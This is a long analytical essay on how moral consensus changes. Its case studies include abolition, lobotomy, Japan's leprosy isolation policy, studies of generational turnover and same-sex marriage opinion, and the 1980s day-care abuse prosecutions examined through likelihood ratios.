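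The planters did not regard wage labour as an adequate substitute for slavery. The act of 1833 gave slave owners 20 million pounds, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, and required most freed people to keep working for them without pay as "apprentices". After apprenticeship ended in 1838, Jamaica's sugar output roughly halved. Planters in Trinidad and British Guiana found a substitute only after slavery had been abolished, when they brought in indentured workers from India.

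Pleasants's thesis is more plausible when applied to the British public, since most petitioners owned no slaves and already lived in a wage economy. *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, a study of anti-slavery petition data, argues that industrialisation shifted power towards groups that had different values and little economic stake in slavery. This keeps Williams's idea that industry mattered without requiring manufacturers to profit from abolition. British mills kept spinning cotton grown by American slaves because nobody else could supply enough of it, which also fits Pleasants's thesis.

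Other countries fit the pattern to varying degrees. Vermont had few slaves and outlawed slavery in its constitution of 1777. Brazil, whose coffee planters depended on slaves, kept slavery until 1888, by which time the planters of São Paulo were recruiting Italian immigrants at public expense. The clearest exception is the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Slavery was extremely profitable there, and the enslaved rose up and ended it in the 1790s, before their owners had conceived of another way to grow sugar.

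### How technology changes a practice

A new technology can make a practice easier to give up. Hopster and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. Some people already think a practice is wrong but find it too hard to stop, and an easier alternative lets them act on what they believe. Others have never considered whether it is wrong, because they see no alternative and take it for granted. A substitute might prompt them to ask, which would change their moral views as well as their behaviour.

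Technology also affects what people see. Activists use hidden cameras and social media to show the public how farm animals live, while industrial farming has moved most of those animals out of sight. In his interview about abolition, Brown compares people who buy meat in a shop, far from the farm, with British buyers of sugar, who were just as far from the plantation.

The most detailed example that Hopster and colleagues give is duelling, which British gentlemen abandoned by the middle of the nineteenth century. Pistols replaced swords in the eighteenth century and made duels safer. Early pistols were so inaccurate that fewer duellists died, and since few men carried one, tempers could cool while somebody fetched the weapons. Hopster and colleagues propose that duelling declined even though it was safer because a pistol, unlike a sword, required little training, so businessmen and tradesmen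 could fight duels too. Aristocrats had valued duelling because it set them apart, so it lost its prestige once these other men could take part.

This explanation is uncertain, because the historian Robert Shoemaker, who supplied most of the facts about pistols, rejects the idea that middle-class duellists caused duelling to decline by making it vulgar. In the London cases he studied, the great majority of duellists were still gentlemen in the last quarter of the eighteenth century, although the share of other men had grown. He credits a gentler ideal of manhood, together with lawsuits and newspaper statements, which gave men other ways to defend their reputations. If he is right, these substitutes partly explain the decline. On either account, men could give up duelling without discovering that it is wrong to kill a man over an insult.

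Some substitutes exist only because people already had moral objections to the existing practice. In the 1950s the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick helped pay for the research that produced the contraceptive pill. Many developers of plant-based and cultured meat likewise want to end factory farming, and some builders of AI models hope to replace animal testing.

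Meat also shows how much this view depends on what counts as an available substitute. A vegetarian diet has been an option for centuries, and nearly a third of Americans in a 2015 survey said animals should have the same rights as people. Yet meat production in Europe and North America has risen steadily since the 1960s. Many meat-eaters say they dislike the taste and texture of the alternatives, so for them no adequate substitute exists yet.

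### Lobotomy and chlorpromazine

In November 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began treating mental illness by destroying nerve fibres that connect the frontal lobes to the rest of the brain. By the following March he had results for 20 patients, whom he had followed for between one and ten weeks. He reported that seven were much better, seven were somewhat better and six had not changed. He declared the first patient cured, but she never left the mental hospital.

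José Sobral Cid, the psychiatrist who had provided the first patients, objected almost at once. At a meeting in Paris in July 1936 he said they had come back to him "diminished" and dismissed Moniz's theory as "cerebral mythology". His warning had little effect. In the United States the neurologist Walter Freeman and the surgeon James Watts took up the operation, and by 1942 they were reporting that 63 per cent of their patients had improved. Moniz shared the Nobel Prize in 1949.

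A treatment that sent patients home, or at least made them quieter, met an urgent need in mental hospitals. Jansson (1998), in *Controversial Psychosurgery Resulted in a Nobel Prize*, describes the chains, straitjackets and covered baths that staff had used to restrain patients. In 1943 American mental institutions admitted 100,000 new patients and discharged only 67,000.

The largest British survey seemed to show that lobotomy did this. It covered patients in England and Wales between 1942 and 1954, and traced 9,284 of them. Some 41 per cent had recovered or greatly improved, 28 per cent had improved slightly, 25 per cent were unchanged, 2 per cent were worse and 4 per cent had died. Patients with depression and similar disorders did best, with 63 per cent recovered, against 30 per cent of those with schizophrenia.

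The survey had no comparison group. Baur (2013), in *Family influence and psychiatric care*, found that doctors in Devon's mental hospitals judged the results of the new treatments they gave, and usually published them before they could know the long-term effects. In 1964 Kenneth McKenzie and George Kaczanowski compared lobotomised patients in Ontario with similar patients who had not had the operation, and found that the operation gave no clear advantage after five years.

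What the doctors meant by improvement also matters. In 1949 an American psychiatrist reported that nurses and doctors repeatedly described lobotomised patients as dull, apathetic and childlike. A Swedish mother said of her daughter, "She is with me in body but her soul is in some way lost." Staff on a ward with too few nurses might well have recorded the same young woman as a success.

The first effective substitute for lobotomy changed who had the operation without ending it. Most early patients had depression. After electroconvulsive therapy, introduced in 1938, soon proved very effective against depression, surgeons increasingly operated on people with schizophrenia instead. Little in the early results justified this, since none of the 12 people with schizophrenia among Freeman and Watts's first 80 patients had improved markedly.

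Psychiatrists in Paris introduced chlorpromazine, the first drug with a definite effect on schizophrenia, in 1952, and the United States approved it in 1954. If lobotomy ended because this drug replaced it, the number of operations should have stayed high until about then. American surgeons performed roughly 5,000 lobotomies in 1949. Their cumulative total reached about 10,000 by August of that year and about 18,600 by 1951, or about 4,500 a year in between if the later count ran to the middle of 1951. These totals are too rough to show a small decline, but they suggest that the rapid growth of the 1940s had stopped before the drug arrived and that the number of operations had not begun to collapse.

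Psychiatrists' recollections support this. Lehmann says in *Perspectives in Psychosurgery* that lobotomy's reputation had already suffered by the early 1950s and that the new drugs then eclipsed it. Jansson also thinks its best years were over by 1949, but he says American operations fell steadily only after 1954. Staudt, Herring and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*, describe years of professional and public criticism and conclude that drugs "finally turned the tide". They include *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest* among the works that turned the public against lobotomy, but the novel came out in 1962, too late to explain a decline in the 1950s. Criticism probably stopped lobotomy from spreading further, and chlorpromazine then gave hospitals a reason to stop using it.

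The Soviet health ministry banned lobotomy in December 1950, before there was a drug to replace it. A French chemist first made chlorpromazine that same month. Lehmann, who dates the ban to 1951, attributes it mainly to poor results and partly to Marxist philosophy. Vasily Gilyarovsky, the psychiatrist who led the campaign against lobotomy, also benefited from a state drive to make medicine conform to Ivan Pavlov's teachings. Soviet surgeons had operated on only a few hundred people, so hospitals had little to give up. The ban still shows that doctors could abandon lobotomy without a good replacement if they had not come to depend on it.

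### Leprosy isolation in Japan

Japan kept confining people with leprosy for half a century after a substitute became available. Leprosy, or Hansen's disease, is a bacterial infection that damages the nerves and can disfigure people who go untreated. Japan began to confine some patients under a 1907 law, and in the 1930s local campaigns to rid each prefecture of leprosy helped extend confinement to all patients. The country's 13 national sanatoria had admitted 56,575 people by 2010, according to *The current status of neglected tropical diseases in Japan*.

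In 1941 doctors at a leprosy hospital in Louisiana began treating patients with the drug Promin. Other countries then moved from quarantine towards open treatment, as *Barriers to Promoting Advance Care Planning for Residents Living in a Sanatorium* recounts. Promin reached Japan in 1946, and doctors there soon reported good results. Many of their colleagues remained unconvinced because patients might relapse, according to *Termination of the leprosy isolation policy in the US and Japan*. The patients formed a national federation and lobbied parliament, which voted money for the drugs in 1950. A year later the sanatoria officially discharged the first 35 people whose health had improved.

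In 1953 parliament nevertheless passed a new Leprosy Prevention Law that kept compulsory isolation. Kensuke Mitsuda and other sanatorium directors had asked for stronger powers, and patients had protested with hunger strikes and sit-ins. The law had no provision for discharging patients, so many died in the sanatoria long after the drugs had cured them, as the National Hansen's Disease Museum's *Issues Related to Hansen's Disease* explains.

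A defender of the substitute view could say, probably correctly, that isolation met needs that Promin did not, such as the directors' wish for authority and the neighbours' wish not to see disfigured people. But anyone can rescue the view after the fact by finding some need that the substitute failed to meet. The stated purpose of isolation in 1946 was to prevent infection, and a drug that cured the infected should have been enough to replace it.

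Promin may have undermined the law slowly. Officials had largely stopped enforcing it by about 1970, so it was more or less abandoned closer to 25 years after the drug arrived than 50. By then many residents had nowhere to go. They had lost touch with their families, some were disabled, and they expected prejudice outside. Some also feared that repeal would cost them their homes and medical care. Officials lost almost nothing by leaving an unused law in force.

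Parliament repealed the law when people inside the system asked for it. Fujio Otani, a former senior official at the health ministry, publicly called for repeal in 1994, and the country's leprosy specialists admitted the following year that they should have acted sooner. The health minister, Naoto Kan, apologised in January 1996, and the repeal passed that spring, more than 30 years after Mitsuda's death in 1964.

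In 1998 thirteen former patients sued the state in Kumamoto. The trial brought out evidence of sterilisations, forced abortions, coerced labour and harsh punishments, according to a review of *Kindai Nihon no Hansen-byō mondai to chiiki shakai*. The plaintiffs faced two large legal obstacles. Japanese courts almost never held the state liable for failing to repeal a law, and they rarely made exceptions to the 20-year limit on claims, as the International Association of Democratic Lawyers' *The Campaign to Seek Compensation for Japan's Policy* points out.

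On 11 May 2001 the court ruled for the patients on both points. It found that isolation had been unnecessary since at least 1960 and that parliament's failure to act had been unlawful from 1965, and it counted the 20 years from the repeal in 1996. The court awarded the plaintiffs, who by then numbered 127, a total of 1.82 billion yen, about 14 million yen each on average, according to The Japan Times' *Ex-Hansen's disease patients welcome closure* (2001). Two weeks later, *Statement by Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi Concerning the Swift and Comprehensive Solution* (2001) announced an "extremely exceptional decision" not to appeal. The Government of Japan's *Government Statement* (2001), issued the same day, disputed the court's view of legislators' liability. Parliament soon offered compensation to other former patients.

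### Stopping without admitting a wrong

The people who replaced lobotomy did not conclude that it had been a moral error. Jansson, a psychiatrist and former member of the assembly that awards the Nobel Prize in medicine, wrote in 1998, "I see no reason for indignation at what was done in the 1940s". He argued that doctors had no alternative then and that Moniz deserved his prize. Heinz Lehmann, who had run one of the first North American trials of chlorpromazine, thought in the early 1970s that surgeons had operated on some patients too hastily and that doctors had wrongly denied the operation to others.

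Jansson's defence has some force, because a doctor in 1945 who could offer a suicidal patient nothing else was in a different position from a doctor in 1965. But the lack of an alternative cannot excuse everything, since it did not prevent anyone from running a controlled trial or from asking patients for their consent when they were able to give it. Chlorpromazine spared people an operation on their brains, but it did not settle whether they could refuse treatment. Baur reports that staff in Devon gave sedatives and other treatments by force when they thought it necessary, and that coercion in psychiatry continued even after hospitals began to move patients into the community.

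When Parliament ended slavery in the British Empire, it compensated the owners for their lost property and paid the enslaved nothing, although many of its members had come to think slavery wrong. In Japan, prejudice against people with leprosy continued after both the cure and the court's ruling. In 2003 a hotel in Kumamoto Prefecture refused to let a group of former patients stay.

A substitute can still make a mistake easier to admit. Doctors who no longer perform an operation have less to lose by examining its effects, and the survey of lobotomy in England and Wales appeared in 1961, when lobotomies were already becoming less common. But few people feel urgency about a practice that has stopped. Norway agreed to compensate its surviving lobotomy patients in 1996, more than forty years after chlorpromazine became available.

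## The view that generations change and minds do not

When Norway agreed to compensate its lobotomy patients in 1996, few of the doctors who had operated in the 1940s can still have been practising. An institution may admit a mistake more easily once nobody in charge had a part in it. Some people think moral change usually works this way. They believe most people settle their opinions when young and keep them for life, so a consensus breaks up only as its supporters die and people with other opinions replace them. In their view, witnesses, trials and lawsuits may influence the young but rarely convert anyone who has defended a practice for decades.

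The physicist Max Planck gave the best-known version of this view. He wrote that a new scientific truth does not win by convincing its opponents, but because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" that is used to it.

### The deaths of star scientists

If Planck was right, older scientists should accept new theories more slowly than younger ones. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reports that studies of particular scientific revolutions found little support for this. It suggests that scientists of any age would lose too much by ignoring a real revolution. The paper therefore examines ordinary biomedical research, where an eminent person's preferences might delay a good idea for longer.

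From a list of 12,935 leading life scientists in the United States, the researchers identified 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, software found other papers on the same subject by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. Each cluster of papers counted as a subfield, giving 3,076 in total. The researchers compared these with 31,142 similar subfields built around papers by leading scientists who were still alive. Activity in the two groups followed parallel trends before the deaths and diverged afterwards, which is good evidence that the deaths caused the divergence.

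After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison group would predict, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, which could have been chance. But the number of newcomers' papers that ranked in the top 1 per cent for citations rose by about 38 per cent.

Azoulay and his colleagues think their results lend some support to Planck, but the results match his claim only loosely. Most of the newcomers were established scientists from other subfields rather than young researchers. They brought in more recent ideas but usually did not overturn what the star had taught. They did not produce more research overall, since they wrote less about their previous subjects. The study measured who entered a field, so it does not show whether anyone already in it changed their mind.

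Few of the stars could have shut rivals out directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review applications for federal grants, and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge someone so eminent. Fewer of them also seem to have entered the field after the death if the star's collaborators held influential positions, so one death may not be enough to open a field. Japan's leprosy law, for example, stayed in force long after Kensuke Mitsuda died. Azoulay told the American Economic Association that the contributors who are blocked today will later block others.

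### Whether adults change their minds

In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later so few did that the question was dropped from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined whether changes like this happen because adults change their minds. They used 183 questions that the survey put to the same people three times, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014.

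A person may give a new answer without having changed their mind, perhaps because they misread the question or reacted to that week's news. To distinguish these cases from lasting changes, Kiley and Vaisey predicted each person's third answer from the first two. If people make lasting changes, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If they have settled views and sometimes stray from them, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

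For example, in three successive interviews, 2,259 people said whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, should have given the same answer at the third interview as at the second. In fact, 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change.

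This question showed more lasting change than most. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, and on most of the others it affected fewer than 1 per cent of people. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) extended the work to more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence that most views settle before adulthood.

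One good reason not to conclude that adults hardly ever change is that four years is a short time. A change that affects 1 per cent of people every two years could affect a fifth of them over forty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six surveys that followed people for much longer, argues that short studies can miss lasting changes that follow major life transitions.

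The method also cannot detect a shift that everyone makes together. If every respondent became slightly more tolerant between two interviews, the model would not count this as people changing their minds. This may explain a disagreement about marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey attribute growing support for legalisation mainly to turnover. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* compared people born in the same years across nearly five decades of the survey, and found that changes of belief within those groups mattered more. It found the same for gay marriage, but turnover accounted for more of the change on the other six questions it examined.

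### How to separate turnover from changed minds

Comparing people of the same age at different times does not show how much of a shift in opinion came from people changing their minds and how much from new people entering the age group. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* reports that support for same-sex marriage among Americans aged 18 to 34 rose from 47 per cent in 2006 to 71 per cent in 2014. But about half of the 2014 group were children in 2006, so they were not part of the earlier group.

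It is better to follow a cohort, meaning people born in the same year or period. Cohort replacement is the part of a change in average opinion that comes from turnover, and within-person change is the part that comes from living people changing their minds. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh proposed a simple way to estimate the contribution of each from ordinary surveys, which question different people every time. The researcher fits this equation to all the answers:

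opinion = *a* + *b* × survey year + *c* × birth year

Here *b* is how much opinion changes per year among people with the same birth year, and *c* is how much opinion differs between people born one year apart and surveyed at the same time. Multiplying *b* by the number of years between the first and last surveys gives the change within cohorts. Multiplying *c* by the rise in the respondents' average birth year gives the change from replacement.

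Suppose support for banning some practice rises from 30 per cent in 2000 to 50 per cent in 2020. The equation gives 0.6 percentage points for *b* and 0.5 for *c*. The average birth year rises by only 16 years, from 1955 to 1971, because the population is getting older. Change within cohorts is then 0.6 × 20, or 12 points, and replacement is 0.5 × 16, or 8 points. So 60 per cent of the rise comes from change within cohorts and 40 per cent from replacement.

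No survey lets this method fully separate the effects of growing older, living through a particular time and belonging to a particular cohort, because a person's age is the survey year minus their birth year. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* describes hundreds of studies that have not produced agreement on how to handle this. In the invented example, if ageing by itself lowers support by 0.2 points a year, the events of the period must have raised it by 0.8 points a year to produce the observed rise of 0.6. The true difference between neighbouring cohorts is then only 0.3 points, because the older one has also aged a year more. The estimates would still be 12 and 8 points, but we would have to interpret them differently.

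Change within a cohort is also only a net figure. Pacific Standard's *Gay Marriage* describes a survey in which 28 per cent of the people who had rejected a restrictive definition of marriage in 2006 accepted it when asked again. Others moved in the opposite direction, and the overall percentages barely changed. Firebaugh's method would count almost none of this as within-person change.

### Same-sex marriage

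American opinion on same-sex marriage changed too quickly for generational turnover to be the main cause. The share of Americans who thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.6 per cent in 1988 to 59.2 per cent in 2016. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld 2017) compared this change with changes in hundreds of other attitudes that two national surveys measured repeatedly, and found that none changed as much or as fast. Support for letting a poor woman have an abortion if she cannot afford more children, by contrast, fell from 48.9 per cent in 1972 to 43.9 per cent in 2016.

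In *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) applied Firebaugh's method to a related General Social Survey question, asked since 1973, about whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The share who answered "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. The table gives the paper's estimates in percentage points, with shares of the total in brackets. The parts don't add up exactly because the method fits straight lines to uneven data.

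| Period | Total change | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 (57%) | 4.9 (29%) |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 (79%) | 8.2 (31%) |
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 | 27.2 (58%) | 17.4 (37%) |

Until 1991, generational replacement pushed acceptance up, but existing cohorts were becoming less accepting at about the same rate, so overall acceptance barely changed. The method can't show whether people grew less tolerant as they aged or conditions at the time made people of all ages less tolerant. After 1991, existing cohorts began to grow more accepting, and from 2002 this contributed more than twice as much to the rise in acceptance as replacement did.

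Repeated interviews with the same people support the same conclusion. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change on all six of their questions about gay rights, which they call perhaps the most striking pattern in their results.

Rosenfeld gives two reasons why people changed their minds. First, American political leaders had been uniformly hostile to gay rights until Bill Clinton courted gay voters in his 1992 campaign, and opinion began to improve in every birth cohort that year. Second, many more Americans learned in the 1990s that they had a gay friend or relative. If the second reason is right, testimony deserves much of the credit, but the evidence for it is open to doubt. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* points out that people who know someone gay are more supportive partly because gay people tend to come out to those they expect to be accepting.

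The newest figures show that minds can also change back. Gallup (2026) found 65 per cent support for same-sex marriage in May 2026, down from 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, but support has now fallen three years in a row. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) report that the decline is mostly among Republicans. Republican support fell from 55 per cent in 2021 and 2022 to 37 per cent, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026).

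Generational turnover cannot explain this decline. Only about one American adult in twenty dies in four years, and the young people who replace them are more supportive. Among adults under 35, 78 per cent favour same-sex marriage, against 52 per cent of those aged 55 and over. Some of the decline among Republicans may reflect supporters leaving the party or opponents joining it, but switching parties does not change the national figure.

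Gay rights is one exception among 183 questions, so a defender of Planck could fairly say that his view still describes opinion in general. But gay rights may be a better guide than the average survey question to practices that a society comes to see as grave wrongs. Kiley and Vaisey expected lasting change on the issue because it was prominent and political leaders had changed their positions, and such practices also tend to become prominent. Psychiatrists also reversed their position on homosexuality in 1973 too quickly for turnover to explain, since most of them had already been in the profession when the protests began.

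### Turnover as a detector of error

Even if moral consensuses changed mainly because younger generations replaced older ones, the change would be poor evidence that the old view was mistaken. Suppose each new generation drops 30 per cent of the mistaken norms it inherits. If it also drops 30 per cent of the sound ones, its rejection of a norm is no evidence either way about whether the norm was right. Rejection by the young is evidence against a norm only if they reject mistaken norms more often than sound ones.

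Youth alone gives little reason to expect this, because the people who die include those who remember why a norm exists. In a 2015 Pew survey, 41 per cent of Americans under 30 thought parents should be free to decide whether to vaccinate their children, compared with 20 per cent of those aged 65 and over, many of whom could remember polio epidemics. Generational turnover also does not push opinion steadily in one political direction. *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, a study of 42 survey questions from the 1970s and 1980s, found that Americans born after the Second World War were not consistently more liberal than the cohorts before them.

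Generational turnover also supplies no evidence of its own. If younger people think differently about a practice, something must have led them to, such as a victim's account, a news story or different schooling. Kranjac and Wagmiller found that the effect of turnover shrank by 46 per cent once they allowed for changes in the population's education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics. Nearly half of the apparent effect of turnover may therefore reflect broader changes in American society that showed up most in the young.

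Generational replacement is also slow. It raised acceptance of same-sex relationships by 17.4 points in 45 years. At that rate, acceptance would have taken about a century to rise from 12 per cent to a majority. The people a practice harmed die too, as they did in North Carolina, so a country that waits for the practice's defenders to die will lose many of the witnesses.

The best reply is that newcomers can weigh evidence more freely. A surgeon who has operated on infants for thirty years and then reads that they feel pain has to consider what he has done to thousands of them, while a student has no such past to reconsider. Kanwaljeet Anand was a doctoral student when he measured newborns' responses to surgery, and the scientists who revived subfields after their leading researchers died had not built their careers there.

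This reply is plausible, but it applies more to people who are new to a practice than to people who are young. Of the 108 questions on which Kiley and Vaisey found any lasting change, 22 showed a consistent difference by age. Younger people changed more on 14 of these and older people on the other eight. If a lack of investment in the practice is what matters, an institution can bring in outsiders to review its work or limit how long anyone runs a department, rather than wait for its older members to die.

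Newcomers also need evidence to weigh. In the decades before Anand ran his trials, younger doctors replaced most of the medical profession, but they learned to operate on newborns in much the same way as the older ones had.

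## When testimony, courts and the press created the error

Witnesses, courts and newspapers can create moral errors as well as expose them, but people who credit them with exposing errors mostly cite cases in which the charge was true. In the 1980s and early 1990s, American children told investigators that nursery teachers and parents had raped them, killed animals in front of them and worshipped Satan. Juries convicted and reporters spread the story. Nobody found the satanic cults, and courts have since cleared dozens of the people who went to prison. In the same years, true accounts of patients left in pain helped persuade American doctors to prescribe opioids far too freely. Testimony, trials and reporting are useful for exposing error only if people can tell at the time whether they are sound.

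### How much an account should count for

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose 60 per cent of abused children would report abuse in a certain kind of interview, and 20 per cent of other children would say the same. A report then has a ratio of 3. If both figures were 60 per cent, the ratio would be 1 and the report would tell us nothing, however upsetting it was to hear. The rule for using the ratio is:

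posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose the odds that a particular teacher is an abuser start at 1 to 1,000. One account with a ratio of 3 raises them to only 3 to 1,000. Ten independent accounts, each with a ratio of 3, multiply the starting odds by 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, which raises them to about 59 to 1, a probability of more than 98 per cent.

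Now suppose that one interviewer questions all ten children, believes the first, and presses the other nine until they agree. Perhaps 99 per cent of children would give in if the teacher were guilty and 98 per cent if the teacher were innocent. Each later account has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, and all ten together multiply the odds by only 3.3. A juror who treats the accounts as independent will overstate the evidence by a factor of about 18,000.

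### The day-care prosecutions

In August 1983 Judy Johnson told the police in Manhattan Beach, California, that Ray Buckey had molested her two-year-old son. Buckey worked at the McMartin Preschool, which his family ran. The police wrote to about 200 parents, naming him and asking them to question their children. The letter asked them to keep the matter strictly confidential, but according to the trial-history website Famous Trials, most of Los Angeles soon knew. Johnson's claims grew stranger. She said Buckey's mother had taken the boy to a church where he saw a baby beheaded and had to drink the blood. Interviewers at a local charity, Children's Institute International, questioned several hundred current and former pupils and concluded that most of them were victims.

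Wayne Satz, a television reporter, broke the story in February 1984. He said more than 60 children had described molestation, pornographic films and the killing of animals. The Los Angeles Times' *Reporter's Early Exclusives Triggered a Media Frenzy* (1990) describes rival stations as desperate to catch up and quotes one of their reporters, who remembered "hysteria in the newsroom". Satz often reported the defendants' denials and warned that questioners might have planted some of the allegations. But he also began a relationship with the social worker who had conducted many of the interviews. She said it started about two months after his first broadcast. He stayed on the story for almost two more years and maintained that he never had a conflict of interest. Even so, viewers were not getting independent accounts from the reporter and the interviewer.

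A prosecutor claimed that the teachers had taken "millions" of pornographic photographs and films. The FBI, the customs service and the local police looked for them and found none. Satz's own team also searched and found nothing, which he did not report. When the Los Angeles Times asked whether he would have broadcast a picture if he had found one, he answered, "You bet." His viewers would have heard about a successful search but not a failed one, so they couldn't learn anything from his silence.

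The best record of how investigators questioned children comes from the case of Kelly Michaels. In April 1985 a nurse in New Jersey was taking a four-year-old boy's temperature rectally when he said that his teacher did the same to him at nap time. The teacher was Michaels, a college senior who had worked at the Wee Care nursery for seven months without a complaint. She answered questions for nine hours and passed a lie-detector test. In 1988 a jury found her guilty on 115 counts, and the judge sentenced her to 47 years.

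The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Margaret Kelly Michaels* (1994) reviews transcripts of interviews with 34 of the children. The investigators asked all but five of them questions that suggested sexual acts had taken place. They told 17 that other children had already said Michaels did bad things, and 15 that she was in jail for it. They praised children who accused her, showed displeasure with those who denied abuse, and gave mock police badges to those who cooperated. The investigator who conducted most of the interviews said he regarded an interview as the start of a child's healing, which assumes the child had been harmed. None of the children described sexual abuse when simply asked what they remembered.

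The jury had little physical evidence, but it heard testimony from children who were not lying. The Supreme Court of New Jersey observed that a witness whose memory an interviewer has altered is likely to be completely convinced that the memory is true, so the witness's manner will not reveal the error. Cross-examination, which is good at catching people who know they are deceiving the court, is much less useful for exposing a sincere child's mistakes.

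Prosecutors also asked how a child of four could know about such things without living through them. For *Characteristics and Sources of Allegations of Ritualistic Child Abuse*, Goodman, Qin and colleagues interviewed children aged 3 to 16 in a laboratory. They found that none knew of satanic sexual abuse, and judged that children were unlikely to invent such stories by themselves. Ideas that did not come from a child's own imagination could have come from abuse, as the prosecutors implied, or from the interviewer.

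Some experts told juries that abused children often deny the abuse or take an accusation back. This is true of some children, but it doesn't make a denial evidence of guilt. If abused children are more likely than other children to make an accusation, they are less likely not to make one, so the absence of an accusation is evidence against abuse. An investigator who counts both an accusation and its absence against a teacher is making a mathematical error, and leaves the child no way to clear the teacher.

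### Testing the McMartin questions

Psychologists later measured the effects of such interviews. In *More than suggestion*, Garven, Wood and colleagues (1998) arranged for a man to visit preschool children and tell them a story. Afterwards, interviewers asked the children about things he had not done, such as tearing a book. They asked 30 children simple suggestive questions. With the other 36, they added techniques from the McMartin transcripts, including telling a child what others had said, praising the expected answer, and repeating a question when the answer was unwelcome. The first group answered 17 per cent of the questions with false accusations, and the second group 58 per cent.

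These rates limit how strong the evidence from an accusation can be. Even if every child who had seen the man tear a book said so, an accusation obtained with the McMartin techniques would have a ratio of 1 divided by 0.58, or 1.7. With suggestive questions alone, the maximum would be 5.9.

Garven and colleagues (2000) looked at praise and disapproval separately in *Allegations of wrongdoing*, a follow-up with 120 children aged 5 to 7. Praise and disapproval raised the rate of false allegations of ordinary misbehaviour from 12 to 35 per cent. When asked about fantastic events, such as a helicopter ride away from the school, the children agreed that they had happened 52 per cent of the time if the interviewer rewarded such answers and 5 per cent if not. They kept to their stories in a second interview without rewards.

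The experimental percentages should not be applied directly to court cases, because saying that a stranger tore a book is very different from saying that a familiar teacher committed rape, and no ethical researcher could run the closer experiment. But the real interviews were also longer than the experimental ones, and some children went through them repeatedly for nearly two years. *Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases* (2006) compares transcripts from the two cases with interviews by an ordinary child protection service and finds suggestive techniques much more common in the two cases, so these methods were not simply how everyone questioned children at the time.

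### How the convictions came undone

The McMartin case produced no convictions. The charity had filmed its interviews, and jurors who watched them complained that the questions were leading. In January 1990 they acquitted Buckey's mother on every count and Buckey on most of his. A second jury could not agree on the rest, and prosecutors dropped the remaining charges. By then Buckey had spent about five years in jail, and the case had cost the county more than 13 million dollars.

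An appeal court overturned Michaels's conviction in 1993, after she had served five years. The next year the state's Supreme Court ruled that before trying her again, prosecutors would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that each child's account was still reliable despite the questioning. They dropped the case. Researchers had helped the defence with a brief on children's memory. The *Amicus Brief for the Case of State of New Jersey v. Michaels* (1994) explains that psychologists had until recently studied the effect of a single misleading question about a dull event, which is unlike most of what happens to a child in a criminal investigation. So some of the knowledge that would have protected Michaels did not exist when the investigators first met the children.

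The National Registry of Exonerations reports that in Kern County, California, courts or prosecutors cleared 20 imprisoned defendants between 1991 and 2008, mostly after the children withdrew their accusations. Its newsletter *'Satanic Panic' Exonerations* counts 60 exonerations nationally in cases of this kind, from convictions between 1984 and 1998. Melvin Quinney's son, whose testimony helped convict him in 1991, recalled that he told adults nothing had happened, but that this "wasn't a good enough answer for them".

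Testimony, courts and the press had spread the error, and they also helped to correct it, though slowly. Former child witnesses testified again, appeal courts read transcripts, and reporters went back to old files. Snopes' *satanic panic* (2017) recounts that Dan and Fran Keller, who ran a day-care centre in Austin, Texas, spent 21 years in prison before a journalist and a lawyer found inconsistent testimony and evidence that the defence had never seen. The district attorney eventually declared them "actually innocent", according to the ABA Journal's *Day care providers who blame satanic panic for 21-year prison stint*.

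The claim about cults failed a broader test. Goodman and her colleagues surveyed thousands of American clinicians, as well as prosecutors, police and social services, about ritual abuse and about abuse connected with ordinary religion, such as assaults by clergy and attempts to beat the devil out of a child. Respondents often had convincing evidence of the religious abuse, including injuries, confessions and convictions, which shows that the survey could find real abuse. Hard evidence for satanic cults was "scant to nonexistent", although the stories involved murder and cannibalism, which ought to leave more traces than a secret assault does.

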